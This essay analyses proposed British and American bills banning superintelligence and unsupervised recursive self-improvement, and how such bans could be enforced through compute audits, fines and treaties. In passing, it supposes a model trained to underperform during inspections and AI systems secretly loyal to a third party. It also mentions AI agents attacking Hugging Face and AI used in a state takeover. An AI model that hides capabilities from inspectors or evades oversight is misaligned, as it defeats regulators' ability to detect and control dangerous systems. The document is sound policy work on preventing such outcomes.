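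Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the leading companies' models already have at least two forbidden traits. Someone who downloaded a sufficiently capable model to a laptop would also possess an illegal system. Even Company D could be guilty if its loan software ran on one of these models, although the reason would be unrelated to gradual disempowerment.

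The article also criticises the bill for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. McKinnon's comparison with drunk driving answers this criticism, since legislatures often forbid conduct because it is dangerous, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

But this answer does not justify such a broad ban. Lawmakers set the alcohol limit using evidence of how many people drivers kill at different blood alcohol levels, and drivers can check their own level with a cheap device. There is no comparable evidence on how much automation of AI research is dangerous. The phrase "could lead to" sets no threshold, and almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence.

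Supporters have a better reply, which is that the rest of the bill creates a department to grant charters for advanced AI, and this would make little sense if almost every advanced system were already illegal. Courts try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another pointless, so a judge would have good reason to decide that "automate" means doing nearly all of the research without people. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies would have a chance to fix their models before anyone went to prison.

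That interpretation is plausible, but a company could not be sure a court would accept it. According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Such a bill could have far fewer side effects, but only if it specified how much of the research AI would have to do, and how independently, for the work to count as recursive self-improvement.

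Companies can also evade a list of forbidden features. From 1994 to 2004, the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles partly based on features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold rifles that fired in much the same way. AI developers would find this harder, because the ability to do research is much more central to an AI system than a bayonet mount is to a rifle. But they could train a model to refuse research tasks during inspections, so the law should cover abilities that a developer could easily restore.

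### Takeovers by people

Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could use. Anyone who accepts this will worry mainly about AI that nobody controls. Under Company E's plan, however, the AI does exactly what the executives tell it to.

Both bills would still cover E if its system was powerful enough. The British definition applies to a system that can subvert the government or the police, whether it acts on its own initiative or on orders. Under the American bill, a system that can disempower humanity would be illegal even if a person has to tell it to start. E might reply that it plans to disempower only one country. That defence would have failed for a coup in the US under the September summary, which expressly included overthrowing the US government.

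But E may not need such a powerful system. It could use millions of ordinary AI agents to run a police force, watch opponents and replace civil servants who refused to cooperate. No single agent would outperform people at most tasks or be able to overthrow a state. A court might treat the agents as one system, but neither definition plainly requires this. Both bills ban a tool that could help with a takeover, but neither makes it a crime to use weaker AI for one.

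### The five companies under each wording

The table shows how each wording would apply to the five companies, assuming that lawmakers change the ecocide wording to cover damage to people's control over their future instead of damage to the environment.

| Wording | A: AI successors | B: Controlled superintelligence | C: Automated research | D: Decision software | E: Takeover of a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
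| Postericide | Only if people would nearly die out | Probably, if failure could kill nearly everyone | Possibly | No | No |
| Omnicide | Only if it means to kill everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Ecocide, adapted | Yes, unless the benefits justify it | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably |
| British draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves each stage and it is not reckless | Probably not | Only if its AI is powerful enough |
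| American bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if its software runs on a banned model | Only if its AI is powerful enough or has a banned trait |

The offences scholars have proposed cover too little because they require death, intention or knowledge of a likely disaster. The bills cover A and B, so they are much better suited to stopping the plans that worry people most. They also cover C, but only by defining precursors in a way that could criminalise security firms, evaluators and people who own a copy of an existing model.

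No wording covers gradual disempowerment. D might break the American law by accident, but it could then switch to a weaker model and keep replacing human decision-makers.

### A narrower wording

Lawmakers could keep the useful parts of both bills and remove most of the side effects with five rules:

1. Nobody may train or use a superintelligence without a licence. A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms experts at most kinds of intellectual work on a published list.
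2. Nobody may let AI systems direct research into more capable AI without a licence, unless a person who understands each major step approves it in advance.
3. Nobody may supply a public authority with an AI system that secretly obeys someone else.
4. Nobody may use AI to take or keep public power by preventing elections, legislatures or courts from removing the people who hold it.
5. These rules bind governments as well as companies.

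The first rule covers A and B. A could not get a licence, because its whole purpose is to end human control. B could get one if it proved that people would still be able to correct its system or switch it off. The definition should treat copies that work together as a single system, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Developers do not always know how capable a model will be before they train it. They should need a licence if they intend to build a superintelligence or realise there is a real chance they will. A company that produced one by accident should have to stop and report it immediately, and should not face prosecution if it had taken the required precautions. ControlAI's draft would create a similar system for reporting accidents. Only individuals who knew what they were risking should face prison. A company that did not know but should have could face a fine.

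The second rule covers C without making every coding assistant illegal. Engineers could still use AI to write programs, run experiments and suggest ideas, as long as somebody competent decided what to do next. A company would need a licence if its research moved too fast for anyone to follow. Hacking and the other precursor skills could lead to inspections or stricter licence conditions, but improving them would not be a crime in itself, which would protect the London security firm.

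The third and fourth rules are for E. Using AI in an election campaign would remain legal, because voters could still remove the winner. The rule against secret loyalty is probably more useful than the rule against coups, because nobody could prosecute the leaders of a successful coup. Inspectors could check a system for hidden instructions before a police force bought it, though they might not find them all.

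This wording would not cover some dangers. A specialised cyberweapon, for example, might do enormous damage without outperforming experts at most kinds of work, so ordinary laws on weapons and hacking would have to cover it. The published list would also give the regulator a lot of power, so the legislature should vote on the list and on any major change to it.

D could still legally sell its software, and a criminal law should probably allow that. A rule for D's customers would be more useful. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a computer, and in many cases they can ask for a human review. This helps someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected, but it does little about gradual disempowerment if the reviewers always agree with the software. A regulator could check how often reviewers overturn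 the software's decisions, and could require banks and ministries to show that their staff can still do the work without it.

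## Whether a prohibition could be enforced

No court could punish a company that had already removed humanity's control permanently, so a ban on superintelligence has to be enforced while the company is still preparing. England's Treason Act of 1351 dealt with a similar problem by making it a crime to plan the king's death, since a plotter who succeeded might then choose the judges.

### What inspectors could see

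Physical preparations are the easiest to see. Developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each and can be made in very few factories. Including cooling, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about as much electricity as 11,000 American homes, and it is hard to hide that much use from a power company.

It is harder to see what the chips are doing, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers.

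The online version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* concedes that basic audits would not be reliable enough during a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Larsen and Dean think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Audits that accurate would be good enough to slow an industry down, but not to prove that nobody had broken a ban. If a company had a million H100s, 6% of them could perform 6 × 10^25 operations in a month, six times the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause begins.

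Smuggling also makes chips harder to track. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, which could perform about 10^26 operations in a month if they were all in one place. A register that followed each chip from the factory would be harder to evade than customs checks.

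Inspectors could also detect a prohibited project through its funding and staff. A company that raises billions has to tell investors what the money is for. Few people can do the research, and inspectors could interview those who do. They could also read test results if they had access to the company's computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk staff have. A statute should make such access a legal right, because a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

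### What a fine would deter

Suppose a company with a turnover of £50 billion secretly tries to build a superintelligence in Britain. Under ControlAI's draft, the main fine could reach 10% of turnover, or £5 billion. If the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most £2.5 billion.

Now suppose the project costs £20 billion and has a 20% chance of earning £1 trillion if nobody stops it. If the authorities catch the company in time, they destroy the system and the company earns nothing.

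| Chance of getting caught | Expected prize | Cost of the project | Expected fine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £100 billion | £20 billion | £2.5 billion | Gain of £77.5 billion |
| 90% | £20 billion | £20 billion | £4.5 billion | Loss of £4.5 billion |
| 99% | £2 billion | £20 billion | £4.95 billion | Loss of about £23 billion |

The size of the fine hardly matters, since a company with a 50% chance of getting caught would still expect to gain £55 billion if the fine were ten times as large. Early detection matters much more, because it keeps the company from getting the prize. Similarly, criminologists have found that people considering ordinary crimes respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

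Dissolving the company, as the American bill proposes, would be a bigger threat. If shareholders stood to lose all of a £500 billion company, a 50% chance of dissolution would cost them £250 billion on average, far more than they could expect to gain. But they might doubt that a government would dissolve it. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A government would be even more reluctant to close a company whose software runs hospitals and banks.

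Prison affects the people who make the decision. An executive who owned 1% of the company would expect to gain about £775 million from the project in the first row of the table, but would also have a 50% chance of a long sentence. Few people who are already rich would accept that. Prison would not deter executives who expected a superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court, or who believed that a worse company would otherwise build one first. The authorities would have to find and stop those executives.

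### Employees who report their employer

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18%.

People who join a secret project are probably less likely than average to report it, but the law can reward and protect them if they do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Ten percent of a £5 billion fine would be £500 million. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, but mainly those whose job is to deal with safety risks. A ban should protect every employee and contractor, and override any agreement to keep the work secret.

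Automation weakens this safeguard. If AI does the work of 180 of those 200 people, a project that would probably have come to light within a year could stay secret for several years. This is another reason to require a person to understand and approve each major step in AI research.

Companies can also report themselves. Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. An AI law could offer similar leniency to the first executive or company to reveal a joint project. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so victims also need a way to report incidents to the AI regulator. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the July break-in and told the police before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests.

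### If other countries carry on

Even a well-enforced ban might only move the work abroad. The argument goes like this:

1. If one country bans superintelligence, developers elsewhere will keep trying to build it.
2. They will succeed almost as soon as the banned companies would have.
3. Their system will be at least as dangerous to everyone, including people in the country with the ban.

Therefore, the ban costs that country a lot and makes nobody safer.

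The first premise is probably true today, but a country's ban can influence others. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that they were losing business to rivals who could still pay bribes, so the American government pressed other countries to adopt similar bans, which most rich countries agreed to do in 1997. Twenty years would be far too slow for AI. But the example also shows that a country can punish its own companies for what they do abroad.

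The second premise depends on which country has the ban. A British ban would cause little delay on its own, because Google DeepMind could move its work to California. An American ban would matter more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. That company would then have to go beyond the level at which the Americans stopped, with fewer chips and no American models to learn from, so the ban could delay superintelligence by more than six months.

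The third premise is weaker if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence. Suppose five American and two Chinese companies would each build one, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 30%. If the American companies stop, it falls to about 10%, or to 19% if the Chinese companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The ban would increase the risk only if the remaining companies were much more careless, or if a careful American company would have used its own superintelligence to stop them.

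People who worry that China would succeed in controlling a superintelligence have a better case. The Chinese government might then dominate everyone else, and a ban in America alone would make that more likely.

The argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban in one country than against a temporary one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes roughly this view in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that the world may need a pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that America adopts alone. According to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Representative Casar says the United States should also pursue international agreements, as it did during the Cold War.

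### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose an international agreement to limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce it worldwide, potentially for decades.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
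|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |

The MIRI limit is much stricter than the American bill, whose pause starts at 10^25. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the MIRI limit allows. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would track down existing chips and register new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored building. This threshold fits the limits fairly well, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips, and later might rely on tamper-proof devices installed on them.

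The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work by other means.

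Scher and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the agreement they propose. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. A government might run a secret project, and a country that openly left the agreement could use its existing chips before anyone stopped it. A new kind of AI that needed far fewer chips would make the limits ineffective. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

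The agreement was meant to stop AI development before AI could do much of the research on new AI, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. METR's findings in November suggest that this point may be close or already past. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore need more intrusive inspections than this one provides for.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a rival plan, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A takes the opposite approach to research, making all of it public so that dozens of companies could catch up. Larsen and Dean, who helped write *AI 2040*, think their own proposal to limit research computing to 15% would gain only about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

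### Cheaper AI and limits on computing power

Any fixed limit on computing gets weaker as AI gets more efficient. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

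This is the cost of running a model, not of training one, and its fall also reflects cheaper chips and more competition. The rate of decline varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. For training, Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was.

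At that rate, in about six years 16 H100s could train a model in a month that matches one trained today with 10^25 operations. If the computation needed fell 13-fold a year, this would take two and a half years. A developer who trained for a year instead of a month could do it sooner. The MIRI agreement lets anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, so it relies on the research ban to slow this progress.

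SB 53's threshold is 10^26 training operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

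The next day, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user replied, in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the news covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more computing power. Both have a point, since a limit could still catch the largest projects in 2027, but with less room for error than people thought.

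Regulators could limit pretraining loss instead of computation, as OpenAI's Pachocki suggested in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later training can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

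Kaplan would instead measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but inspectors can't test a model until it has been trained, while they can count chips beforehand. A ban should use computing power to decide whom to inspect, and tests of what models can do to decide what is illegal.

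A ban has to stop the first dangerous model, because copies spread. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the leading models. Once millions of people could run a superintelligence at home, no regulator could find every copy. Smaller models might take longer to reach that level if nobody built the leading ones, since their developers often learn from them.

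### How earlier bans have held

Governments have banned other dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

| Ban | How easily others can detect a violation | Reward for breaking it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hard, because weapons laboratories resemble medical ones | An uncertain military advantage | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 20 years |
| Nuclear tests | Easy, because explosions shake the ground | More reliable weapons | More than 2,000 tests before the 1996 treaty, and about ten in the next 29 years |
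| Cloning human babies | Hard at first, but a genetic test can confirm it | Little money and some fame | No confirmed birth |

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory's work violated the treaty banning biological weapons, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders had no inspectors there and could not prove otherwise until Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

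The nuclear test ban has done better. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, even though the ban is not formally in force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. More than 300 monitoring stations make a secret test very difficult, and the countries with the most advanced weapons had already tested them many times.

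Human cloning is a weaker precedent for an enforceable ban than it seems, because the law may not be the main reason it hasn't happened. Many countries forbid cloning, but it is also dangerous for the mother and child, and hardly anyone wants it. The United States has no federal ban, and no cloned baby has appeared there either.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce than the ban on nuclear tests, because training a model produces no seismic waves and an illegal data centre looks like a legal one. It would be easier to enforce in one respect than the ban on biological weapons, because a small laboratory can grow anthrax but cannot yet make advanced chips. Violators would gain more than they would from breaking either of those bans, so it would need better inspections than either has had.

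### The politics in December 2026

Neither the British nor the American bill is likely to become law soon. The British government told Figueiredo that a ban on superintelligence was not the "right approach", and Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely pass. They can succeed if ministers give them parliamentary time, as they did for the bill from a backbencher, David Steel, that legalised most abortions in Britain in 1967. Sobel would need similar help from a government that opposes his bill.

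In the United States, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, according to Fortune. Sanders and Casar also have little time to pass their bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it will expire and they would have to introduce it again. If the new Congress passed it and Trump vetoed it, overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

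A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement has better prospects. According to Reason, Casar has called it a priority for the new Congress, but when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. Representative Ro Khanna is planning his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

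Some of the companies want something similar. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and reports that one of Amodei's proposed principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent it. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November. The companies' support could make a narrow ban easier to pass, but they might also try to weaken its wording.

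Such a ban would be hard to enforce by counting chips, because a chip count would not show whether a person or an AI system chose the next experiment. Inspectors would need to see the company's records and talk to its researchers. Faisal describes a simpler rule, proposed by Amodei, requiring companies to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance using the dates in the computer logs, provided the company had not altered them.
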